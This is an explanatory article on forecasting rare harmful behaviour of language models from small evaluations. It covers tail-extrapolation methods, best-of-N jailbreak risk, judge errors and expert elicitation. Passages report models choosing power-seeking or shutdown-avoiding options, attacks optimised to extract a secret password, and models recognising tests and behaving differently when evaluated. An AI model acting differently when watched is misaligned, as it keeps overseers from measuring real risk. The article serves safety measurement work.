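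The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50, yet 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The average is high because a minority of very large misses dominates it. If the 72% were off by 0.5 orders of magnitude on average, the other 28% would have to be off by an average of 4.8, a factor of about 60,000, to bring the overall average to 1.7. Even if every forecast in the 72% were off by a full factor of ten, the rest would still have to be off by a factor of about 3,000. A developer who relies on a single forecast therefore has roughly a one-in-four chance of a very large error. In the longer-range case that Jones and colleagues highlight, from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten.

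Forecasts can miss by this much because the probability of one exact sentence can be tiny. The average absolute error was under 0.02, but this is weak evidence of accuracy, since a forecast of zero would also achieve that whenever the true risk is below 0.02.

The gap between the methods is widest for the behaviour frequency. The researchers forecast it only when fewer than one query in $m$ exceeded the threshold, so an evaluation would typically contain no such query. The log-normal forecasts were off by a factor of several thousand, because a quantile estimate that is slightly too low can make a high-risk query seem far rarer than it is. The Gumbel-tail forecasts were typically off by a factor of six. Averaging these forecasts over many random evaluation sets halved their error in orders of magnitude, so much of the error came from chance differences between evaluation sets, which a developer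 with only one set can't remove.

### Tests closer to real use

A model can give dangerous instructions in many wordings, so the probability of one exact sentence understates the risk. Jones and colleagues instead estimated the risk of each query to Claude 3.5 Haiku by counting how many sampled outputs contained a key word. They sampled 100 outputs for each of 10,000 queries (500 where harmful outputs were very rare). From 100 to 1,000 evaluation queries, they forecast the highest risk among up to 10,000 queries, with an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude. Using the highest risk in the evaluation as the forecast gave an error of 0.47.

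Forecasts are most useful to a developer when no evaluation query has a risk above 50% but some deployment query does. The forecasts exceeded 50% in three-quarters of these cases, though this figure does not measure how often the method raised false alarms. The errors were small partly because the chosen substances had risks large enough to show up in a few hundred samples.

In the tests on misaligned choices, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 107 two-option questions in which one option meant seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. These tests involved no attempt to misuse the model. The researchers varied the system prompt, the standing instruction that sets up an assistant for a particular job, generating about 100,000 versions across 21 fields of work and 15 tones of voice. They measured risk as the probability that the model would choose the misaligned option.

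The Gumbel-tail forecasts of worst-query risk had an average error of 0.06 orders of magnitude, or 0.05 in absolute terms, compared with 0.12 on both measures for the baseline. These errors are much smaller than those for harmful sentences, largely because the probability of picking one of two options is rarely tiny. When no system prompt in the evaluation had a risk above 50%, the Gumbel-tail errors rose to 0.19 orders of magnitude and 0.14 in absolute terms, compared with 0.28 and 0.18 for the baseline. The two methods did about equally well when the researchers combined the answers to ten questions into one measure. A model's multiple-choice answers may differ from what it does when it acts freely.

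Jones and colleagues also used the forecasts to decide whether a tester with a fixed budget, looking for the riskiest query, should generate many queries with a cheap model or fewer with an expensive one. Choosing by forecast was right in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was better in more settings. When the two options' results differed by more than a factor of 100, choosing by forecast was right 79% of the time.

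In all these tests, the evaluation and deployment prompts came from the same generator, and the simulated deployments were at most a few thousand times larger than the evaluations. Jones and colleagues argue that forecasting for billions of prompts requires only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. But checking the extrapolated line at that scale would require measuring a comparable number of prompts.

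### New wordings and unseen prompts

The evaluation also needs to include the wordings that people will use. In the paraphrasing test by Angell and colleagues, Phi-4's estimated risk on one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about one in a million, but it was 19% on the riskiest of 25 rewordings. For the same request, the risk rose from about one in eight million to 28% for Llama-3.1-8B, and from one in 5,000 to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B. Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates the difference, but Angell and colleagues also found a large effect when they checked by plain sampling.

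A benchmark with one wording per request can miss most of the tail. A developer who fits the Gumbel line to the benchmark's original wordings is extrapolating the risk of a population of prompts that her users won't send.

Angell and colleagues used the reworded requests to test a forecast that needs no assumption about the tail's shape. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of evaluation prompts whose risk is at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new prompts has a higher risk is

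$$\Pr\left[\max_{i \le n} p(x_i) > \tau\right] = 1 - F(\tau)^n.$$

Suppose 5 of 2,300 evaluation prompts have a risk above 10%. The chance that a batch of 1,000 new prompts contains at least one such prompt is $1-(1-5/2{,}300)^{1{,}000}$, or 89%.

One experiment used a random 30% of 7,725 reworded requests as an evaluation set to forecast the worst risk among the other 70%, the deployment set. The forecasts matched the results closely at a range of thresholds. This was an easier test than a real deployment would be, because the random split put rewordings of nearly every request in both sets, so few requests in the deployment set were new. The deployment set was also only about twice the size of the evaluation set.

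Unlike the Gumbel-tail method, the formula can't extrapolate beyond the highest risk in the evaluation. For any threshold $\tau$ above that risk, $F(\tau)$ is 1, so the forecast is zero however many prompts arrive. Angell and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by replacing the probability of a fixed sentence in the Gumbel-tail method with their importance-sampling estimates. That would remove one of the main weaknesses of Jones and colleagues' experiments, but the line would be fitted to noisier risk estimates.

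### Repeated attempts at the same requests

Risk also grows when someone repeats the same request. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) forecasts the share of a fixed set of harmful requests that will receive at least one harmful answer within $N$ tries.

They assume that each request has its own success rate per try, $\theta$, and that these rates follow a beta distribution, whose density is proportional to $\theta^{\alpha-1}(1-\theta)^{\beta-1}$. A request with rate $\theta$ gets through $N$ tries without a harmful answer with probability $(1-\theta)^N$. Averaging over the distribution gives the share of requests that still have no harmful answer:

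$$\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)\,\Gamma(\beta+N)}{\Gamma(\beta)\,\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+N)} \approx \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-whole numbers. After many tries, the requests that remain are mostly those with a success rate below about $1/N$. Near zero, the share of a beta distribution that lies below a small value $x$ is proportional to $x^\alpha$, so the remaining share shrinks like $N^{-\alpha}$. The exponent therefore depends on the most resistant requests, whereas the Gumbel-tail forecast depends on the riskiest prompts.

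Researchers first worked out this pattern for harmless tasks, in which a model attempts problems repeatedly. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) modelled problem difficulty with a beta distribution. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) then proved more generally that the unsolved share falls as a power of the number of attempts if and only if the distribution of success rates follows a power law near zero, as the beta distribution does. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) finds $\alpha$ by dividing the number of problems still unsolved by the number solved in the next round, and plotting this ratio against the number of rounds. The points should follow a straight line with slope $1/\alpha$.

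Feng and colleagues estimate $\alpha$ from the number of successes that each request has in $n$ tries, by maximum likelihood. They then start from the measured share $A_n$ of requests with at least one harmful answer and extrapolate:

$$\hat A_N = 1 - (1-A_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

Suppose 60% of requests have produced a harmful answer after 100 tries, and $\alpha$ is 0.4. The forecast for 1,000 tries is $1 - 0.4 \times 10^{-0.4}$, or 84%. A simpler forecast would use each request's observed rate of harmful answers as its true rate. The other 40% of requests would then have a rate of zero, so the forecast could never exceed 60%.

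The researchers compared the two forecasts on 159 requests from HarmBench, using two models, two judges and three ways of generating attempts. From 100 tries per request, they predicted the share of requests that would produce at least one harmful answer in 1,000 tries. The average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the simpler forecast. In five of the twelve combinations, though, the true share was above 98%, which makes a small error easier to achieve. The forecast was too low in nine of the twelve, by as much as 6 points. The test also extrapolated only tenfold, much less than most of the Gumbel-tail experiments did.

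## Why tail forecasts of model behaviour go wrong

Using more evaluation prompts reduces the random variation in a tail forecast, but it doesn't correct errors caused by a judge's false positives or by a model behaving differently when it recognises a test. A developer therefore needs to know which errors affect her forecast before she pays for a larger test.

### Noise, curvature and missing kinds of prompt

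Schwarzer and Niekum analysed the errors of the Gumbel-tail method, which fits a straight line to the highest risk scores in an evaluation and extends it to the size of the deployment. Let $q(y)$ be the score that one prompt in $e^y$ exceeds. The highest of $M$ evaluation scores lies near $y = \ln M$ and the highest of $N$ deployment scores near $y = \ln N$, so the line has to cover the distance between them. For tails that bend only gently, they proved that

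$$\text{forecast} - \text{highest deployment score} \approx T + C - G.$$

Here $T$ is noise from relying on a few top scores, $C$ is the effect of curvature in $q$, and $G$ is the gap that results when the evaluation set lacks a rare, risky kind of prompt.

The noise tends to make the forecast too high. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a 1-in-1,001 score and the tenth highest as a 1-in-100 score. Over many evaluations, the true rarities of these two scores have geometric averages of about 1 in 1,780 and 1 in 105. The gap between the scores therefore reflects a 17-fold increase in rarity on average, but the method fits the line as if the increase were tenfold, which makes the line too steep. If the deployment is ten times the size of the evaluation, the average excess is 0.79 times the slope of $q$. In the earlier worked example, an excess of that size would raise the forecast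 for 10,000 prompts from 0.2% to about 0.5%. This bias may help explain why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too high more often than too low.

A developer can remove the average excess by assigning slightly different rarities to the top scores, though individual forecasts will still vary. Fitting the line to more scores can reduce that variation, but the added scores come from more ordinary prompts, which may not follow the same line as the riskiest ones.

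A straight-line forecast is too high if scores rise more and more slowly as prompts get rarer, as they do for a normal distribution, and too low if the rise speeds up. The direction of the error can also change with the size of the evaluation. Schwarzer and Niekum used flagged or toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, to forecast the highest probability that Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, would begin its reply with an offensive word. The deployment was always ten times the size of the evaluation. On average, the forecasts were too low with 1,000 evaluation prompts and too high with 25,000. A safety margin chosen from small tests could therefore be wrong for a larger test.

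A forecast will be too low if the evaluation misses a kind of prompt that is especially likely to elicit the behaviour. Suppose one prompt in 5,000 uses a trick that often works. An evaluation of 1,000 prompts has an 82% chance of containing none of them, while a deployment of 100,000 will contain about 20. If the evaluation contains none, the fitted line describes only the other prompts, however well it fits them. The developer would need about 15,000 random prompts for a 95% chance of including at least one that uses the trick. If she suspects that the trick exists, she can deliberately include more examples and reweight them, as Williams and colleagues suggest doing in simulated deployments.

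Forecasts based on small evaluations of real prompts can be much too low. Schwarzer and Niekum tested eleven open models, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, on WildChat prompts marked as toxic. They measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word, using only 44 evaluation prompts. For every model, the median forecast was too low at some deployment size. At each model's worst size, the true highest risk was 5 to 246 times the forecast. These figures overstate the typical error because they are the worst for each model, and they cover only one behaviour. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

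### Training a model so that its tail is forecastable

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. At each training step, they randomly split a large set of prompts into a small evaluation set and a large simulated deployment set. They fit the line to the top evaluation scores and compare it with the top deployment scores, using the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_j w_j\left(\hat Q(y_j) - Y^{(j)}\right)^2.$$

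Here $Y^{(j)}$ is the $j$-th highest deployment score, $\hat Q(y_j)$ is the line's forecast for it, and the sum covers only scores rarer than any in the evaluation set. The weights $w_j$ weight each tenfold increase in deployment size equally. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce this loss, with a penalty for changing the model's ordinary behaviour.

A model could also become more predictable by becoming more dangerous, for example if training raised the evaluation scores until the line reached the worst deployment score. To guard against this, training discards any part of an update that would raise a prompt's risk score. In an early experiment without this safeguard, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the worst risk on unseen prompts rose from about 11% to over 50%. The safeguard can still fail because all prompts share the same parameters, so an update that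 lowers one score can raise another.

One of the two main experiments was a game in which Qwen3-0.6B had to keep a password secret. Each evaluation set had 44 prompts and each deployment set had 891, including a few attacks that an automatic search had optimised. Most evaluation sets contained none of these attacks. On passwords that the model had not seen in training, the method reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, while ordinary safety training and a statistical correction of the original forecasts each reduced it by a factor of less than 6. The typical error fell from a factor of 57 to less than 2, and the worst risk fell by about 40 orders of magnitude.

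In the other main experiment, researchers trained a small agent to reach a goal on a grid while avoiding traps. The new method reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, but training the agent simply to perform better reduced it by a factor of 15. The new method did better only after the researchers also corrected each agent's forecasts statistically, which raised its factor to 52 and the other's to 26.

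Optimising a model for its own forecast can make the forecast unreliable if the score stops measuring the behaviour that matters. The password score, for example, is the probability that the reply's first token is the password, so training could have lowered it by teaching the model to reveal the password later. To check, Schwarzer and Niekum sampled 8,064 longer replies from a 4-billion-parameter model before and after training. The original model revealed the password in 388 replies, and in 170 of those it did so only after the first token. The trained model never revealed it. Training also improved the forecasts of five methods it had not used, so it had not merely exploited a quirk of one fitting procedure.

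Schwarzer and Niekum's first training runs on the toxic WildChat prompts went wrong in this way. The forecasts improved greatly, but the models tested afterwards had stopped giving usable replies and mostly produced asterisks. The penalty for changing ordinary behaviour applied to a token that opens the model's reasoning, so it missed the damage to the reply. They don't count these runs as evidence for their method. They then moved the penalty to the reply and limited how far the risk scores could rise or bunch together. The new models answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally, and the squared error fell by a factor of 3.2.

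These experiments don't show what happens with a kind of attack that was absent from training. Training may bring every known attack close to the line and leave an unknown one far above it. The tail would then look reassuringly straight in every test the developer could run. She should therefore check the trained model with attacks and measurements that she kept out of training. The training also requires deployment-sized sets of prompts, so the method is most useful when she expects to make many forecasts from small evaluations.

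### Estimating the shape of the tail

The Gumbel-tail method assumes a shape for the tail. A developer can instead estimate the shape from the scores above a high threshold $u$. For a wide range of distributions, the amount by which these scores exceed the threshold approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution:

$$\Pr[S-u>y \mid S>u] \approx \left(1+\frac{\gamma y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\gamma}.$$

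Here $\gamma$ and $\sigma$ are the shape and scale from the extrapolation rule in the previous section. If $\gamma$ is zero, the formula becomes $e^{-y/\sigma}$, an exponential tail. If $\gamma$ is negative, the ceiling lies $\sigma/|\gamma|$ above the threshold. An error of 0.3 in $\gamma$ can greatly change a distant forecast, as the earlier table of three tails shows.

An apparent difference in tail shape can be entirely due to sampling error. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) used the toxicity classifier Detoxify to score models' continuations of text openings from RealToxicityPrompts. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding random noise to the inputs of Qwen2.5-3B seemed to raise the tail-shape parameter $\gamma$ from 0.69 to 0.97. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009. The pilot had only 100 scores above the threshold for each version, which gives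 the difference a standard error of about 0.26.

Zhou wanted to know whether the tail's shape reveals anything about a model beyond its mean and tail mean. To prevent false findings, he set five checks that a comparison of two models must pass:

1. The models have nearly the same mean score. The whole 95% confidence interval for the difference must lie within a small tolerance.
2. They have nearly the same average over their worst 10% of scores, by the same kind of test.
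3. Each has enough scores above the threshold: at least 500, and more if the difference of interest is small.
4. A standard goodness-of-fit test does not reject the generalised Pareto distribution for either model.
5. Moving the threshold up or down by two percentile points changes each estimate of $\gamma$ by less than 0.05.

Even then, the two estimates of $\gamma$ must differ by more than 0.10 and have confidence intervals that don't overlap. A developer forecasting the tail of a single model can skip the first two checks but needs the other three.

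The sample-size formula for the third check follows from the standard error of an estimated shape, which is about $(1+\gamma)/\sqrt{n}$ with $n$ scores above the threshold. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference $\Delta$ at the 5% significance level, each model needs

$$n \ge \frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2(1+\gamma)^2}{\Delta^2} \approx \frac{15.7\,(1+\gamma)^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

Detecting a difference of 0.10 when $\gamma$ is near zero takes 1,570 scores above the threshold, or 31,400 prompts if the threshold is the 95th percentile. With the pilot's values of $\gamma$, it would take more than three times as many. The formula gives a minimum, because Zhou's requirement that the confidence intervals don't overlap is stricter than the test the formula is based on.

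The goodness-of-fit check exposed a different mistake. With 30,000 prompts, the four models had estimated shapes between 0.91 and 1.21, which would mean very heavy tails. But Detoxify scores can't exceed 1, so their tails can't be heavy in this sense, and the check rejected the fit for three of the models. Zhou converted each score $s$ to log-odds, $\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$, which have no upper limit. All four models then passed the check at the 99th percentile, with shapes between −0.18 and 0.

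The high estimates at the 95th percentile, which falsely suggest a heavy tail, probably arise because most of the scores were tiny. For tiny scores, the log-odds almost equal the logarithm of the score, so an exponential tail in the log-odds looks like a heavy tail in the raw scores until they get close to 1. Zhou attributes the false heavy tail to the cap at 1, but he proves only that scores piled up at a cap drive the estimate towards −1, as happened for one model at the 99th percentile.

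The stability check ruled out one more false finding. At the 97th-percentile threshold, one pair of models passed the other four checks with a difference of 0.139, but the estimates shifted too much at neighbouring thresholds. No pair met all the requirements. Only one pair had means and tail means similar enough to test the question properly, so the result is weak evidence that shape never matters. Zhou used one set of prompts and has not yet shown that a real difference in language-model data would pass the checks.

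### When the judge's mistakes outnumber the failures

Suppose a system fails once in 100,000 outputs. The judge that grades its outputs catches every failure but also flags one harmless output in 1,000. In a million outputs, the judge will flag about 10 real failures and 1,000 harmless outputs. About 99% of the flags are false, and the measured failure rate is about 100 times the true one.

In general, if the true rate is $p$, the judge detects a share $s$ of failures and flags a share $f$ of harmless outputs, then the measured rate $m$ is

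$$m = sp + f(1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{m-f}{s-f}.$$

The correction on the right works well for common failures but not for rare ones. If the developer in the example believes the false-alarm rate is 0.099% when it is really 0.1%, her corrected estimate will be twice the true rate. To measure the false-alarm rate to within about 1% of its value, she would need some ten million outputs that she knows are harmless.

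It usually takes less work for people to review the flagged outputs, which here means reading about 100 for each real failure. This removes the false alarms but doesn't find the failures the judge missed. To find those, reviewers would have to search the unflagged outputs, nearly all of which are harmless.

False alarms make the average failure rate look too high, but they can make a forecast of the riskiest prompt too low. In the earlier example, the 1-in-100 prompt had a risk of 0.0001% and the 1-in-1,000 prompt had a risk of 0.01%, which gave a forecast of 1.7% for the 1-in-100,000 prompt. If the judge flags 0.1% of harmless outputs for every prompt, the two measured risks become 0.1001% and 0.11%. The steep rise between them almost disappears, and the forecast falls to 0.13%. If the false alarms instead cluster on certain innocent prompts, such as chemistry homework, those prompts may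 rank as the riskiest, and the line will be fitted to the judge's errors. Either way, the developer needs to remove the false alarms before she fits the line.

Comparing forecasts with results after release may not reveal these errors. Williams and colleagues used the same automated judges before and after release, so their forecasts could closely match the judges' later flags even if those flags were wrong.

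### Changed users and adaptive attackers

Two populations of prompts can look almost identical overall and still have very different tails. Schwarzer and Niekum proved that, for large enough deployments, no limit on two common measures of overall difference can rule out a large gap between the tails. For example, a new kind of attack that makes up one prompt in 50,000 hardly affects any average, but a deployment of 100,000 prompts will contain about two such attacks.

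The researchers also deliberately mismatched the prompts in the password game, using only the mildest of the five families in evaluation and the other four in deployment. The typical forecast error rose from a factor of 57 to about 5,000, and the forecast was too low in 67 of 70 cases. Training the model for forecastability again cut the squared error by a factor of about 59, but the researchers trained it on samples of the shifted prompts, so this is weak evidence that such training would help with changes nobody foresaw.

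A developer can allow for a change in prompts between evaluation and deployment if she can put an upper bound on its size. If prompts above any high level of risk will be at most ten times as common in deployment as in the evaluation, she can forecast for ten times as many prompts as she expects. The change then can't make the forecast too low, although the other errors remain.

Real traffic may shift less than this, at least from one release to the next. Williams and colleagues used conversations from an earlier model's deployment to predict GPT-5.4's rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, then compared the predictions with the rates measured after release. The worst prediction was for calculator hacking, where the measured rate was about 21 times the predicted 1.7 per 100,000. To separate the causes of error, they repeated the simulation with conversations from GPT-5.4's own deployment. Differences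 between the test software and the real product caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the product, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

The remedies are to copy the product's software and tools more faithfully and to use recent conversations. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied as much within one deployment as between successive ones. When they used WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 instead of recent traffic, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. But these are errors in overall rates, which are barely affected by a few unusual users who could determine the worst case.

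Attackers change their prompts in response to the model, so past frequencies are a poor guide to what they will send. In the password game, the mildest prompts never had a risk above 0.7%, but for 25 of 40 passwords, the automatic search found a prompt with a risk above 50%. Such prompts may be absent from traffic until someone publishes one, and then thousands of people may copy it. The developer can search for these prompts and forecast the risk as a function of the attacker's effort, rather than of the number of ordinary prompts.

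### Models that recognise a test

If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the evaluation will underestimate how often it fails in real use. Suppose a model fails on one in 10,000 real requests, but recognises 99% of tests and never fails on those. A million tests would produce about one failure instead of 100, and running more tests would not correct the error. Tests can also overestimate the failure rate, because a model may behave worse when it recognises that its actions have no real consequences.

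There is good evidence that models can tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed twelve models a mixture of 746 test and real conversations and asked which were which. The chance that a model rated a random test conversation as more test-like than a random real one ranged from 76% to 89%, compared with 50% for guessing. Within each company's models, the newest did best. Needham and colleagues (2025) had found scores of up to 83% on an earlier set of conversations. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found the same ability in 37 open models and linked it more to training on instructions than to model size. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier separated test prompts from real ones using the internal activations of each of the six models studied.

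Standard safety tests may be especially easy for models to spot. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own conversations, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of those from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real ones. It seemed to rely mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not notice one unprompted, or act differently if it does. According to Li and colleagues, Apollo Research observed in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs designed to detect scheming. They also cite experiments from 2025 and 2026 in which researchers changed models' safety-related behaviour by altering the internal activations linked to recognising a test. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models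 behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. The paper also reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test. The size of the bias is therefore unknown and probably differs between models and behaviours.

More realistic tests reduce the problem. In the simulated deployments of Williams and colleagues, three measures of test recognition were all within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real traffic. Outside auditors may find it harder to make realistic tests if they have to use another company's conversations. Li and colleagues found that even after a different model rewrote the last nine messages of a conversation, traces of the original model remained and affected how test-like the conversation seemed.

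A developer with access to the model's internals can also suppress the activations linked to recognising a test and see whether failures become more common. If they do, the original test understated the risk. Even if they don't, the model may still recognise tests in a way that suppressing those activations doesn't prevent.

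## Asking human experts for quantiles

A developer can't get some of the numbers in a risk estimate from a model's outputs, however many she samples. She may have no trustworthy test, for instance because the model behaves differently when it recognises one. The harm may depend on events outside the system. For example, she can measure how often her model writes working malware, but not how many criminal groups will use it or how much money they will extort. She may also have to choose safeguards for a system that nobody has built yet.

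In these cases, she can ask experts for quantiles, a practice statisticians call expert elicitation. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) points out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already uses it to estimate the risks of nuclear power plants. The experts' quantiles express their uncertainty about a fixed number, not variation between cases.

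### Making a question answerable

An answerable question names a quantity that someone could in principle observe, along with its units, the conditions and a date. "How dangerous is this agent?" names no such quantity, so no one could later check an answer to it. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, also advise stating how the quantity will be measured and asking at least two subject experts, preferably from outside the panel, to review the draft questions.

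Small gaps in a question's wording can make the answers unreliable. In a pilot study, Murray and colleagues asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group was to create malware with a language model's help, given the hardest test task that the model could solve. The experts wanted to know how strong the target's defences were, how skilled the group was at using language models and how long it had. They also made different assumptions about whether the model could solve the task once or consistently. The researchers discarded the answers of two experts who had misread the question. A later paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), resolves the ambiguity about consistency by defining the hardest task as one that the model solves more than nine times in ten, while it mostly fails or makes mistakes on anything harder.

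### Fixed probabilities and fixed values

A facilitator (the person who runs the elicitation) can choose a probability and ask the expert for the matching value, as in "What failure rate do you think the true rate has a 5% chance of exceeding?" The answer is the expert's 95th percentile. The facilitator can also choose a value and ask for its probability, as in "How likely is it that the failure rate exceeds one in 10,000?" If the expert says 5%, then one in 10,000 is the expert's 95th percentile. Each answer gives one point on the expert's distribution, and a few points show its rough shape.

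Asking experts for an extreme quantile is risky because few people have a feel for what 5% means. In *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (2019), the statistician Tony O'Hagan describes asking participants on one of his training courses to imagine driving a taxi to Heathrow Airport, a journey of 33 minutes in usual traffic. Some first gave a time that they were 95% confident of beating, and others first gave a time that they were "almost sure" of beating. Both groups' answers averaged about 90 minutes. The sample was small, but if people treat "95%" as "very likely", a facilitator who asks for a 99.9th percentile will probably get much the same number.

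Fixing the value creates a different problem, called anchoring, because people's judgements tend to shift towards a number they have already seen. O'Hagan asked about 180 people how likely it was that the 2011 census had counted more than 8 million Muslims in England and Wales, and how likely it was to have counted more than 2 million. Those who saw the 8 million question first gave higher probabilities for both, on average. A developer who asks only whether the failure rate exceeds one in 100 may therefore get a more pessimistic answer than one who starts by asking about one in a million.

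One solution is to avoid small probabilities and suggested values. In the bisection method, the expert names a value that the truth is equally likely to lie above or below (her median), then splits each half in the same way to give her quartiles. In the tertile method, she divides the range into three equally likely parts. The UK Government's guide *The probabilistic elicitation of subjective data* describes both, along with the probability method, in which the analyst fixes the values and the expert gives probabilities for them, and trial roulette, in which the expert distributes counters among ranges of values. Quartiles are easier to judge than 95th percentiles, but they lie far from the tail, so the analyst has to assume a shape for the distribution to estimate the tail from them.

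An expert who gives her best guess first may anchor on it and set her limits too close. Facilitators therefore often ask for the extremes first, which also makes her think about how the true value could turn out surprisingly high or low.

### The four-step question

Hemming and colleagues recommend a format that lets the expert choose her own probability. She gives the lowest and highest plausible values and her best guess, then says how confident she is that the truth lies between the two limits. They suggest restricting this confidence to between 50% and 100%, because a lower figure would imply that she expects the truth to fall outside her interval.

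The analyst then converts every expert's interval to the same confidence level, usually 80% or 90%, so that the panel can compare them. With a best guess $B$, limits $L$ and $U$, stated confidence $C$ and target level $S$, the new limits are

$$B-(B-L)\frac{S}{C} \qquad\text{and}\qquad B+(U-B)\frac{S}{C}.$$

Hemming and colleagues cite an experiment in which asking people for a confidence level and then changing it reduced overconfidence. The taxi experiment suggests this works because people may give the same "very likely" range whatever percentage the facilitator requests, in which case it's better to let them give that range and then ask how much they trust it.

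Experts give only a lowest, highest and best estimate for the probability of a single event, such as an agent causing a bank outage next year, because asking people how confident they are in a probability tends to confuse them.

Hemming and colleagues also prefer frequencies to percentages or probabilities because frequencies are less easily misunderstood. This especially helps with rare failures, since most people can tell one in 20,000 from one in 200,000 more easily than 0.005% from 0.0005%. But a larger number after "one in" means a smaller risk, so experts can easily swap their highest and lowest rates by mistake. Showing the expected number of failures next to each answer helps catch these errors.

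### A complete question

Here is a four-step question about an invented AI agent:

> On 1 March 2027, a company will release an AI agent that organises files on customers' computers. Consider the first 10 million tasks that paying customers give it under its default settings. A task is a failure if the agent permanently deletes a file that the customer did not ask it to delete. Engineers will count the failures by 30 September 2027, using the agent's logs and confirmed customer reports.
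>
> 1. Realistically, what is the lowest that the failure rate could be? One in ___ tasks.
> 2. Realistically, what is the highest that it could be? One in ___ tasks.
> 3. What is your best guess? One in ___ tasks.
> 4. How confident are you that the rate will lie between your lowest and highest answers? ___% (50% to 100%)

An expert might answer as follows:

| | Failure rate | Failures in 10 million tasks |
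|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 1 in 500,000 | 20 |
| Highest | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Best guess | 1 in 20,000 | 500 |
| Confidence | 70% | |

Suppose the developer wants the expert's 95th percentile. If the developer assumes that the expert thinks the truth is as likely to lie above a central interval as below it, the 95th percentile is the top of her 90% interval. The formula gives $500 + 9{,}500 \times 0.9/0.7$ for the top, or about 12,700 failures, which is one in 790. It gives −117 failures for the bottom, which is impossible. Hemming and colleagues cut such intervals off at the natural limit, which is zero here.

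For failure rates that span several orders of magnitude, it makes more sense to apply the formula to the logarithms. The highest answer is 20 times the best guess, so the new upper limit is about one in 425, which is $20^{0.9/0.7}$, or 47, times the best guess. If the analyst instead assumes that the expert's uncertainty follows a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, the interval widens by a factor of 1.59 rather than 1.29, and the 95th percentile becomes one in 170.

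The same four answers therefore give a 95th percentile of one in 790, one in 425 or one in 170, depending on an assumption the expert never made. Hemming and colleagues use their formula mainly to draw comparable charts for discussion, and they tell experts to correct any interval that doesn't match their beliefs. That correction is essential for a tail estimate, so the facilitator should show the expert the calculated figure and ask whether she thinks there is a one-in-twenty chance that the true figure is higher.

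### The IDEA protocol

Experts can overlook evidence or defer to a senior colleague even when a question is well written. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is designed to reduce these problems. It is a version of the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and then answer again.

| Stage | What each expert does | Problems it is meant to reduce |
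|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Studies the question and answers it privately, without talking to the rest of the panel | Copying others; anchoring on a best guess; overconfidence |
| Discuss | Sees everyone's answers under code names and compares reasons and evidence | Misread questions; overlooked evidence |
| Estimate | Answers again, privately and anonymously | Pressure to agree with the group |
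| Aggregate | Reviews the combined result, which an analyst has calculated | Dominance by one person; forced consensus |

During the first stage, experts may consult any source and anyone outside the panel. Hemming and colleagues suggest holding back background data until the discussion, since experts can anchor on it even when it is irrelevant. In the discussion, the facilitator picks out contrasting answers and asks what could make the true value higher or lower, without seeking agreement.

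Hemming and colleagues illustrate the value of discussion with a question about the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. In the first round, all but one of the experts gave a best guess of 0.50 or less, and the remaining guess was high enough to raise the average to 10.16. After the discussion, three experts changed their answers and the average fell to 0.32, much closer to the true figure of 0.14. This is only one example, and the improvement came largely from correcting a single extreme answer.

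In the invented example, another panel member might point out that the agent moves files to a recycle bin by default, so most unwanted deletions aren't permanent. The expert might then change her limits to one in a million and one in 2,000, her best guess to one in 50,000 and her confidence to 80%. The three calculations now give her a 95th percentile of one in 1,800, one in 1,300 and one in 800. These values differ less than before because her stated confidence is closer to 90%.

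Hemming and colleagues recommend a panel of 10 to 20 people, though they note that accuracy improves little beyond 6 to 12. They choose people for varied backgrounds more than for seniority, which is a poor guide to how good someone's estimates are. They ask at most 15 to 20 questions in a day of face-to-face work, to avoid tiring the panel.

### The Sheffield framework

The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), which O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed, also begins with private judgements but ends with a single distribution that the group agrees on. According to the University of Sheffield, even an untrained facilitator should be able to run it competently by following the documentation.

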